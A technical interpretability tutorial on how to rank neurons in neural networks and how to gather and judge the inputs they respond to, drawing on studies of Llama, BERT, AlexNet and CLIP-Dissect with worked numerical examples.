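A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and every layer adds its output to it. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, while each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons. Some researchers, as in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, rank the entries of the hidden state and call them neurons, while others rank the activations between the two matrices of the MLP. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a good case for the MLP activations in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The nonlinearity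 gives those activations a privileged basis, which the MLP's output lacks. When Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the units behind a model's choice between singular and plural verbs, they needed about a hundred times fewer units with the activations than with the output.

The winning neuron also depends on the position in the text. One task uses phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". Each neuron's score is its estimated effect on that choice. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 had the highest score at the first noun, "secretaries", with 0.151, but scored only 0.037 at the preposition, "near". At the second noun, "cars", neuron 11158 in layer 30 had the highest score, 0.516. Middle-layer neurons seem to represent the subject's grammatical number when the subject appears, and late-layer neurons seem to represent the verb's number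 just before the model produces the verb.

### Three ranking rules

Let μᵢ and σᵢ be the mean and standard deviation of neuron i's activation over the dataset. Let m be an output of interest, such as the logit of a word, which is the score the model gives that word before it converts scores into probabilities. Three common quantities to rank by are

- raw activation: aᵢ(x)
- standardised activation: zᵢ(x) = (aᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ
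- contribution: cᵢ(x) = aᵢ(x) × ∂m/∂aᵢ

Here are three made-up neurons on which they disagree:

| Neuron | Activation | Mean | Spread | Gradient | Standardised | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.40 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.50 |

A has the highest raw activation, B the highest standardised activation and C the largest contribution. A's raw activation is weak evidence about the input, since it is only 0.2 above A's usual value. Standardised activation shows which neuron is most unusually active, so it is the measure to use for finding out what sets this input apart from the rest of the dataset. Contribution estimates how much a neuron's activity adds to m, which makes it the right measure for explaining why the network gave a particular answer.

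Rescaling a ReLU neuron made neuron 1 win on the red car earlier, but it affects only the raw ranking. If you multiply a neuron's activation by four, its mean and spread also grow fourfold, so z stays the same. Its gradient shrinks to a quarter, so its contribution also stays the same.

Standardising has its own bias, because it favours neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the others. Its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so whenever it fires,

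z = √((1 − p) / p).

If a neuron's activation is 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its z-score when active is √((1 − p)/p). This is 3 for p = 0.1, about 10 for p = 0.01 and about 100 for p = 0.0001. Rescaling a neuron's activations doesn't change its z-scores, so a nearly dead neuron can win with a tiny activation unless you also require a minimum activation.

A high z is also more common in some layers than in others. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that the entries of a Llama model's hidden state roughly follow a normal curve over texts of the same class, where a z of 5 is extremely rare. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the activations of MLP neurons instead cluster sharply around zero and have long tails on both sides. For MLP neurons, the share of a neuron's own activations that lie below the current one is easier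 to interpret than z.

The contribution is a linear estimate, since it assumes that m would keep changing at the same rate if the activation fell to zero. Arora and colleagues use a variant called RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. The ranking also depends on the choice of m. They used the difference between two verbs' logits in one task and the sum of the five highest logits in another.

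Measuring activations from zero can also give a misleading winner. If A had a gradient of 0.2, its contribution would be 1.8 and it would beat C, even though its activation is almost the same on every other input. Measuring from the mean, with (a − μ) × gradient, gives contributions of 0.04 for A, 0.38 for B and 1.25 for C, so C wins again. If there is a matching input with the opposite answer, such as the same sentence with a singular subject, the neuron's activation on that input can replace the mean as the baseline.

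Some experimental evidence supports using raw activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compared it with two other ways of picking neurons for a concept, one of which trains a classifier on the activations. Masking the neurons with the highest activations suppressed the concept most and harmed other concepts about as much as masking the neurons picked by the other methods. The comparison did not include standardised activations or contributions, so it doesn't show that raw activation is better than either.

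### Units that are high on almost every input

The main problem in looking for winners is that a neuron can win under the raw rule just because its activation is always high, as with neuron A and neuron 3 in the small layer. Dividing each activation by the neuron's maximum, as *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* does, doesn't solve this. If A's maximum is 10, its relative activation is still high, at 0.90 here and 0.88 on average over the dataset.

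Ranking neurons by contribution doesn't completely solve the problem either. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the same 12 neurons, each in a different layer, in the results for every dataset and at many token positions. They removed all 12 by hand because always-active neurons didn't seem to provide information about any particular task.

A more systematic filter excludes every unit that fires on more than a set share of inputs. Activations in language models are rarely exactly zero, so a unit can be counted as firing on a token when it is among the k most active units. With k = 64 and 20,480 units in a layer, the average unit fires on 64/20,480 of tokens, or about 0.3 percent. A cutoff of 10 percent would remove only units that fire more than 32 times as often as the average. In one analysis, Shabalin and Piotrowski instead removed a fixed number, setting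 the eight most frequently active neurons to zero.

The filter can remove neurons that have a clear feature. For example, a neuron that responds to English fires on nearly every token of an English dataset, and only a dataset with several languages would reveal its feature. The list of excluded units is therefore worth publishing, along with their firing shares.

### Massive activations

The most extreme always-on values in transformers are in the hidden state. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few values there that were up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur only in entries 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They stay nearly the same whatever the input, and they act as fixed bias terms that the model needs to work properly. They also make attention, the step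 in which tokens take in information from each other, concentrate on the tokens that carry them.

If you rank the hidden state at the first token by raw size, the same entry will win on almost any text. Standardising doesn't help. Suppose an entry is 1,000 at one "massive" token in every thousand, and elsewhere has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its overall mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 31.6. At the massive token, its z-score is 31.6, so it probably still wins. At an ordinary token, a value of 5 should stand out, but its z-score is only 0.13. The massive tokens therefore have to be removed before means and standard deviations are calculated.

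Shabalin and Piotrowski left out the first two to eight positions, depending on the analysis. In one case they dropped eight because MLP neurons had extreme negative activations at those positions. Dropping the first few positions may not remove the first full stop, so it helps to check which tokens have the largest remaining values.

Two papers address different parts of what causes massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer. After that layer, the affected token's hidden state keeps nearly the same size and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input. This happens even in Qwen3-4B, which has no special start token, so a fixed start-token embedding can't be the general explanation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes a proposal to remove massive activations by giving attention extra keys and values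 that act as biases. The proposal fits the idea that the model creates massive activations because it lacks such biases.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers a reason why training makes massive activations so large. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, and during training the error signals concentrate on them. A very large hidden state weakens those signals, because the normalisation step that follows divides by its size. When the researchers weakened the signals in another way, the massive activations mostly disappeared but the attention sinks remained. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also separated the two by removing pre-norm, the usual design that normalises the input to each layer. They concluded that pre-norm is largely why the two occur together.

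None of this explains why the extreme values line up with single entries of the hidden state. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) supports an earlier explanation that attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the updates for each dimension separately. If this is right, an entry of the hidden state can stand out because of how the model was trained, without representing any feature of the text.

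### Two features in one gated neuron

In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative. Let g be the input's weighted sum with the neuron's gate weights and u its weighted sum with the neuron's up weights. The activation is

a = φ(g) × u,

where φ is a function such as SiLU that is close to g for large positive g and close to zero for large negative g. A large activation usually needs a large positive g, but u can have either sign. With g = 3, φ(g) is 2.86, so u = 3 gives an activation of 8.6 and u = −3 gives −8.6.

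Shabalin and Piotrowski found that large positive and large negative activations are about equally common, and worked out which inputs produce each. For large g, the activation is approximately g × u, and its gradient with respect to the input is

u × w_gate + g × w_up.

If g and u are about the same size, this points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. These are the neuron's two effective input directions. Their dot product is ‖w_up‖² − ‖w_gate‖², so they are roughly at right angles if w_up and w_gate have similar lengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead say that the two directions are roughly at right angles because w_up and w_gate are.

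A neuron's positive and negative activations can have quite different meanings. According to the automatic descriptions that Arora and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 82 in layer 22 activates positively on the word "than" in comparisons and negatively on pronouns used as subjects.

Each gated neuron should therefore become two candidates before you rank anything:

a⁺ = max(a, 0) and a⁻ = max(−a, 0).

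Splitting each neuron by sign gives two candidates, each with its own mean, spread and top-activating examples. Without splitting, ranking by signed activation would miss all negative winners, and ranking by absolute value would mix the examples of two features. Splitting leaves the contribution unchanged because the activation and the gradient both change sign. It also doubles the number of candidates, so a layer of 10,240 neurons in Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 candidates. ReLU neurons don't need to be split because their activations are never negative.

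### How many winners to keep

One winner rarely accounts for a layer's response. In the table, C provides 1.50 of the 1.99 total contribution, or 75 percent, and B and C together provide 95 percent. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and a single feature can depend on a group of them, as in the modular addition networks. One way to choose k is to add neurons until they account for a chosen share of the summed absolute contributions, such as 90 percent.

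Another way is to set all neurons outside the top k to zero and measure how much the network's predictions change. Shabalin and Piotrowski use k = 32, 64 and 128, and recommend about 64. Without correction, keeping only the top neurons in Gemma 3 4B produced an error in the layer's output larger than the output's variance, so always using the average output would have been more accurate. After they trained a linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions recovered and were closer to the original predictions than with transcoders. The top neurons therefore seem to contain most of what the later layers need, but they can't replace the layer on their own.

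A larger k also includes weaker activations, which are harder to interpret. A language model asked to match text excerpts to neurons did about as well as it did with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A small k is therefore better for finding neurons to describe, while a larger k is better for explaining an output.

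The number of winners can also vary with the input. Arora and colleagues keep every neuron whose contribution is at least 0.5 percent of m. They kept 257 neurons across the whole network for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

A fixed cutoff on activation would also let the number of neurons kept vary, but one cutoff doesn't suit every layer. In the Qwen 3 models, the smallest activation that a top-k rule keeps grows about tenfold from the early to the late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the hidden state growing with depth and to these models not normalising the MLP's output. If the 64th-largest activation is 0.5 in an early layer and 5 in a late one, a cutoff of 2 keeps fewer than 64 neurons in the early layer and more than 64 in the late one.

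A top-k rule within each layer adapts to these differences, but it returns k neurons even when none responds much, as with the grey wall. A reasonable compromise is to average each layer's kth-largest activation over the dataset and use that average as the layer's cutoff. Inputs that produce a strong response then have more than k winners, and others have few or none.

### Ties, margins and stability

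A larger margin between the winner and the runner-up makes the result more trustworthy. When activations are standardised, though, the margin depends on the estimated spread. B leads C by 9.5 to 5.0, but if B's spread were 0.8 on another dataset, its standardised activation would fall to 4.75 and C would win. The raw activation on a given input doesn't depend on the dataset, and neither does the contribution if you measure it from zero.

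Exact ties also occur. If every neuron in a ReLU layer is at zero, most software returns the first one in the list, even though there is no winner. Rounding can also create ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so 9.01 and 9.03 both become 9.0. You can report all tied neurons or repeat the calculation at higher precision.

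Repeating the ranking on several samples from the dataset and reporting how often the same neuron wins shows how stable the result is. For lists of top neurons, the equivalent measure is how many neurons the lists share. Two random lists of 64 from 20,480 candidates share 0.2 neurons on average (64²/20,480), so an overlap of 30 is far above chance. But if the lists come from unrelated datasets, such as contracts and film reviews, a large overlap is more likely to come from always-on neurons. A neuron with a specific feature should keep its rank on new samples of similar inputs and lose it on inputs without that feature.

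## Collecting the inputs a neuron responds to

A neuron that keeps its rank on new samples is worth describing, and the description should be based on four sets of inputs: the top-activating examples, samples from every band of the neuron's activation range, inputs that don't activate it, and synthetic inputs. Many automatic methods use only the top examples, which are easy to find and often suggest one neat concept, but that concept can be badly wrong.

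### How many inputs, and from which data

Ten to fifteen top examples are usually enough. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a baseline method that stores each unit's 1,000 highest activations and samples 15 inputs from them. It also mentions earlier work in which using more than 5 to 10 top examples barely improved descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) draws 10 examples at random from the top 100, repeats this five times, and writes a separate description from each draw. Sampling from a larger pool helps because the ten highest activations may come from near-copies of one text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) removes duplicate snippets that differ only in capitals or spacing, keeps up to 12, and includes up to 18 tokens on either side of the most active token.

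Top examples are a good starting point for a description. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared descriptions based on five of a neuron's top 20 samples with descriptions based on five random samples. For neurons that respond to text, the descriptions based on top samples predicted activations better, scoring 0.240 against 0.149. For visual neurons, the scores were closer, at 0.160 and 0.140. But the test samples also came from the top 20, so the comparison doesn't show how well either kind of description fits weaker activations.

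For the other bands, the number of samples to draw depends on how rare a pattern you are willing to miss. If a pattern occurs in a share q of a band, n random samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a pattern in a tenth of the band, that probability is 35 percent with 10 samples, 12 percent with 20 and 4 percent with 30. Twenty per band is therefore a reasonable minimum.

Bands of equal width, from zero up to the neuron's highest activations, work better than bands with equal numbers of inputs, because most activations are usually close to zero. A gated neuron needs separate bands for its positive and negative activations. It is also important to record how many inputs each band contains, as these made-up figures for a snow neuron show:

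| Band | Inputs in the band | Share of samples with snow |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 95% |
| Middle | 900 | 60% |
| Bottom | 9,000 | 20% |

Someone who looked only at the top band would think this neuron detects snow almost perfectly. The share of inputs with snow averages 58 percent across the three bands, but only 24 percent when each band is weighted by its size, so about three quarters of the inputs that activate the neuron have no snow in them.

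The inputs should come from data similar to what the network was trained on, and from at least two sources. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines chat conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M with web pages from FineWeb. The source affects which units researchers can study, since a neuron that responds to legal phrases may never fire on film reviews. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that the number of SAE features it could score varied with the corpus.

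### The butterfly unit in AlexNet

The best-known demonstration that top examples mislead comes from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* by Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020). They recorded the activations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that most activated unit 1199 in layer fc6, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. Under an earlier criterion, a unit counted as an object detector if more than 75 percent of its top 60 images showed the same object, so this unit qualified easily.

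However, the dataset contained 1,241 Monarchs, and the top 60 included fewer than 5 percent of them. The activations of the rest were spread over the unit's whole range, from its maximum of 95 down to zero, and 72 Monarchs (5.8 percent of the total) had an activation of exactly zero. Gale and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. "Monarch butterfly" therefore describes the unit poorly, even though it fits the top examples well.

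They also reported that over 99 percent of the images above the unit's best threshold were not Monarchs. Even a good detector would accept mostly other images, because Monarchs made up only 0.17 percent of the photographs. A detector that caught 95 percent of Monarchs and wrongly accepted 5 percent of other images would have 1,179 hits and about 36,000 false alarms, so 97 percent of the images it accepted would be wrong. The zero activations for some Monarchs are stronger evidence against the label, since they don't depend on how rare Monarchs are.

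You would not have found those butterflies by sampling silent inputs at random, because the unit was at zero on 596,734 photographs and only about one in 8,300 of them was a Monarch. To find such misses, you have to start with inputs that contain the suspected feature and look up the neuron's activation on each. Random samples are still useful for common features. If none of 50 random silent inputs contains the feature, it probably occurs in fewer than about 6 percent of all silent inputs.

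### Three patterns for one BERT neuron

The choice of dataset can mislead just as badly, because a neuron's top inputs can suggest one clear description in one dataset and a different one in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

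Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 percent of random sets. At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the random sets, so a single reader's impression of ten sentences is weak evidence. Across the datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

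Bolukbasi and colleagues also saw the illusion when they replaced neurons with random directions. Both annotators found patterns for these directions 82 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The neurons they studied were entries of BERT's hidden state. MLP neurons may be less affected because they have a privileged basis.

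Keeping a separate list of top inputs for each dataset is better than pooling the datasets. In 62 percent of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations did not overlap, so a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one of the two. As a simple check, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) counts how many of the component datasets of the Pile, a large text collection, appear among a neuron's top prompts. That study always found at least two. This makes it less likely that a pattern comes from a single source, but it doesn't show what the neuron does at lower activations.

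### What changes across the activation range

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* looked at lower activations in a more recent model, Llama 3.2 3B, using news articles from four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each neuron and class, it computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations and assigned the class the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where τ sets the width. For example, if a neuron's activations on science and technology articles have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a τ of 1 gives a range from 1.7 to 2.3.

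Neuron 1525 is mainly associated with science and technology. Articles near the middle of its activation range for that class were about microprocessors. Those near the upper end also involved business, such as subscription prices for wireless internet, while some near the lower end touched on sports or world news. Someone who looked only at the articles with the highest activations would therefore see the business side of technology and miss the neuron's more typical content.

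These few articles per range can't establish a general rule. The ranges also overlap, especially in early layers and for neurons that rank low for a class. The neurons were entries of the hidden state, as in the BERT study. Even so, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives a good reason to read samples from each range separately, because mixing them could hide a gradual change in meaning.

### Activation maximisation

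Dataset examples have another weakness, which is that things occur together in real photographs. A neuron that is active on ski slopes might respond to snow, skis or blue sky. Activation maximisation constructs an image with whatever raises the activation, whether or not any photograph contains it. The objective is

x* = argmaxₓ aᵢ(x),

where the network's weights stay fixed and the image x changes. The usual procedure starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the activation, and takes many small steps:

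x ← x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) explains why optimising an image to excite a neuron rarely works without further constraints. The result is usually full of fine, noisy patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. This happens partly because many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

The number of pixels also helps to explain the noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of these values, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. A change too small to see can therefore raise the activation more than a recognisable object does.

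One of three common remedies is to penalise high frequencies by maximising aᵢ(x) − λR(x), where R measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. If R adds up the squared differences, a noisy row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 gives R = 3, while a clean edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, gives R = 1. The penalty therefore discourages real edges too, though less than noise.

Another way to avoid noisy patterns is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. A pattern that activates the neuron only at one exact position then stops working, whereas a patch of fur still activates it after a small shift.

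The strongest remedy is a learned image prior. The optimisation changes the input z of an image generator G to maximise aᵢ(G(z)), so every candidate looks roughly like a photograph. This gives the most realistic images, but it can be hard to tell which parts are there because the neuron responds to them and which come from the generator.

A single image, even a clean one, shows only one way to excite the neuron. *Feature Visualization* therefore generates several images at once and rewards differences between them. One neuron at first seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, because its single image had eyes and downward curves. The varied images all had fur, but some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture. Photographs that excited the neuron broadly confirmed this, though one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

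Gale and colleagues used an image generator to make 100 such images for each AlexNet unit and asked five or six people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of these people said yes for only 4.3 percent of units in layer conv5 and 3.1 percent in fc6, compared with 59.3 percent in the output layer. The instructions excluded colours, shapes and textures, so a unit that failed this test could still have had a clear feature, such as a texture.

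### How synthetic images can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can change its synthetic images almost at will. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. They added a classifier E that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and connected the three to a new unit A. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

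A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE).

On a photograph, the second term is zero, so A equals F, while during activation maximisation the first term is zero, so A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in real photographs, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues modified all output units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, in this way, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

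They also found a method that needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually produce far higher activations than photographs, so an added unit with a very negative bias can stay inactive on every photograph and still dominate the optimisation. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this method made the synthetic images of all 512 units nearly identical and left the accuracy unchanged.

Few people who study a neuron need to worry that someone has sabotaged the network, so the test on an unmodified Inception-V1 matters more. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that photographs and synthetic images of the same class produced in each layer. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. The network seems to compute the "cat" output differently for the synthetic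 image. The test covered only output units and one way of generating images, so it doesn't show that every hidden neuron has this problem.

There is also a mathematical limit to what a neuron's most extreme inputs reveal about it. If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, guessing 5 for every input is never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for an unknown neural network, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations can't guarantee a smaller worst-case error. The proof allows for very unusual functions and leaves open how informative synthetic images are in typical trained networks. They recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples as well, which seems right.

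### Sampling images instead of maximising

A 2026 method avoids looking for a single maximum. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how the mix of natural images would have to change to reach a given average activation, while changing as little as possible. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image and s(x) is its activation, the answer is

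q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where a larger β favours higher activations. Here is a made-up example with three kinds of photograph:

| Photograph | Activation | Natural share | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| Some snow | 2 | 9% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| Deep snow | 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 83.7% |

The mix shifts gradually, while a cutoff at an activation of 3 would keep only images of deep snow. Zhou and colleagues also argue that, for rare features, a small change to the cutoff can replace many of the selected images, because most of them lie just above it. Ordinary activation maximisation can instead find an extreme image unlike nearly everything else the unit responds to.

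The method draws images from q with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps, and it nudges each step towards a higher activation. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 100 features of DINOv3, a vision model. Human raters scored how clearly the four images in each set shared a meaning, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. The diffusion method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for an activation maximisation method and 1.95 for one that searches for text prompts.

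This is a substantial improvement in clarity, though only four people rated the images. They didn't score real photographs for comparison, and a clear set of images may still suggest the wrong feature. The units were also transcoder features rather than neurons, so the size of the improvement may differ for neurons. The diffusion model can add natural-looking details that don't affect the unit's activation, so these images need the same checks as any other synthetic images.

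### Neurons that respond to something missing

A neuron can be active partly because something is absent, and even a perfect set of top examples leaves out that part of the explanation. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green. Its top-activating patches showed red and blue pixels, with nothing to suggest that green mattered.

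Their test on larger networks started with the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The patch was either random, one that strongly activated the channel, or one that strongly suppressed it. These are the average activations:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Suppressing patch | Activating patch |
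|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the suppressing patch reduced the activation by 68 percent and a random patch by 10 percent, so covering part of the image doesn't by itself explain the drop. The effect was much smaller in ViT-B/16, a transformer. Some of the suppressing patterns made sense. For example, one channel important for recognising Border Collies was active on parts of Border Collies and suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another breed.

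Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron encodes a concept's absence if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. This definition is broad, because any neuron with negative weights could meet it for some pattern, even one that rarely appears in practice. The test shows that suppression is common and sometimes strong, but a description should mention an absence only if the suppressing concept occurs often enough to matter.

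To find concepts that suppress a neuron, Hesse and colleagues look for the inputs that minimise its value before the activation function. A ReLU turns both −0.1 and −8 into zero, so an irrelevant input and a suppressing one can have the same activation. It is therefore worth storing the pre-ReLU value for every input that produces zero activation, and examining the 20 inputs with the lowest values separately.

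### Neurons that respond to a word form

The "bank" neuron from earlier may respond to the word and not to either of its meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tested how common this is with 407 words in nine language models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. It compared MLP activations at the target word in four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
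| Same word | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money, "bank" of a river |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

In all nine models, activations overlapped more when sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they shared a meaning in different words. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. Word form matters most in early layers. In GPT-2, the difference between the two similarities fell from 0.74 of the full range (from the same word with the same meaning to unrelated words) in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

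Correcting for word form changed the verdict for between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. The correction was conservative, so the true share may be higher, but most of the flagged neurons still looked polysemantic. The effect on individual neurons is therefore smaller than readers might infer from one of the headline figures, that about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form. That figure covers only inputs with ambiguous words.

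Testing a single neuron this way takes a handful of sentences for each meaning of the word and for its synonyms. The paper measures how strongly the neuron separates the two meanings by dividing the difference in mean activation by the standard deviation. If the mean is 3.0 for savings banks and 2.8 for river banks, and the standard deviation is 0.8, the result is 0.25. A neuron with a value below 0.5 counts as not distinguishing the meanings. If it is also much less active on synonyms, it responds to the word form.

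An example from the paper shows why it helps to count how often a unit fires. An SAE feature in GPT-2 had the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". This label was far too narrow, because the feature fired on 47.5 percent of inputs and hardly distinguished the meanings of 232 different words. The paper presents it as a feature for word form, but it responds to "foot", "church" and "dance" alike, so it seems closer to the always-active units that can win without a specific feature.

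### A checklist for the evidence

The numbers below are practical minimums for one neuron, per data source. They don't include the inputs reserved for testing the description.

| Evidence | How many | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 10–15 from the top 100 to 1,000, without duplicates | What the strongest responses have in common | How much of the feature the neuron misses, or what weaker activations mean |
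| Samples from each band | 20 per band, with the band's size | Whether the pattern fades or changes at lower activations | Patterns too rare to appear in the sample |
| Random silent inputs | 50 | Whether a common feature often leaves the neuron silent | Misses on a rare feature, as with the Monarchs |
| Inputs chosen for the suspected feature | 50 or more | How often the neuron fails to respond to it | Other features that also activate the neuron |
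| Images that maximise the activation | 4 or more varied images | Which patterns can drive the neuron, as a source of hypotheses | How the neuron treats ordinary photographs |
| Inputs with the lowest values before the nonlinearity | 20 | Which concepts may suppress the neuron | Whether a concept causes the suppression, until you insert it into other inputs |
| Sentences with one word in two meanings, and with synonyms | 10 per meaning and 10 with synonyms | Whether the neuron follows the word or its meaning | Whether it also responds to unrelated words |

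## Writing a description and scoring it by prediction

A description has to be precise enough that a reader who hasn't seen the neuron's activations can predict them on a new input. "Snow" is precise enough, but "wintry scenes and related themes" probably isn't, because two readers could disagree about whether it fits many photographs. Methods for writing descriptions differ mainly in where the words come from, which can be a fixed list of labelled concepts, a model that matches images with text, or a language model that writes its own sentence.

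### Matching activation maps to labelled pixels

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, needs a dataset in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. For one channel of a convolutional network, the method

1. runs every image through the network and stores the channel's activation map,
2. enlarges each map to the size of the labelled image,
3. marks the pixels where the activation is above a high threshold,
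4. compares the marked pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept, over the whole dataset,
5. gives the channel the name of the concept with the best overlap.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a channel marks 300,000 pixels, "snow" covers 500,000, and 240,000 are in both. The IoU is 240,000/560,000, or 0.43. If "white" covers 2,000,000 pixels and the channel marks 290,000 of them, "white" covers more of the marked pixels than "snow" does, but its IoU is only 0.14 because the union also includes all the white pixels the channel doesn't mark.

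Network Dissection compares pixels, so it can separate snow from the skis in the same photograph. However, it can only choose concepts that someone has labelled, and it picks a best match even when none is good. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, tried a method of this kind on a network trained to recognise bird species. They had no suitable pixel labels for this network, so they used labelled photographs of general scenes. The best matches for the strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22. Neither is relevant to recognising birds, so a match can have a fairly high IoU even when the labelled data are unsuitable.

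### Matching activations to image-text similarities

CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2023, needs no labelling. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, so that an image and a fitting caption end up close together. The method calculates how similar each image in the dataset is to each word on a list, then picks the word whose similarities across the images best match the neuron's activations.

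Here is neuron 4 from the small layer again, with made-up similarities for two words:

| Photograph | Neuron 4 | "snow" | "mountain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Airplane in flight | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Ski slope | 4.4 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Snowy street | 3.9 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Red car | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Grey wall | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The correlation with the neuron's activations is 0.70 for "mountain" and above 0.99 for "snow", so "snow" is the better match. CLIP-Dissect usually measures the match with a form of mutual information, which gives a word a higher score if it fits the activating images better than it fits images in general. A word like "photograph" scores low because it fits every image.

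The word list can be any length, which is a big advantage over labelled pixels. But the comparison uses whole images, so it can't distinguish "ski slope" from "skis" if every ski slope in the dataset also has skis in it. CLIP's mistakes also carry over into the descriptions.

### Logical combinations of concepts

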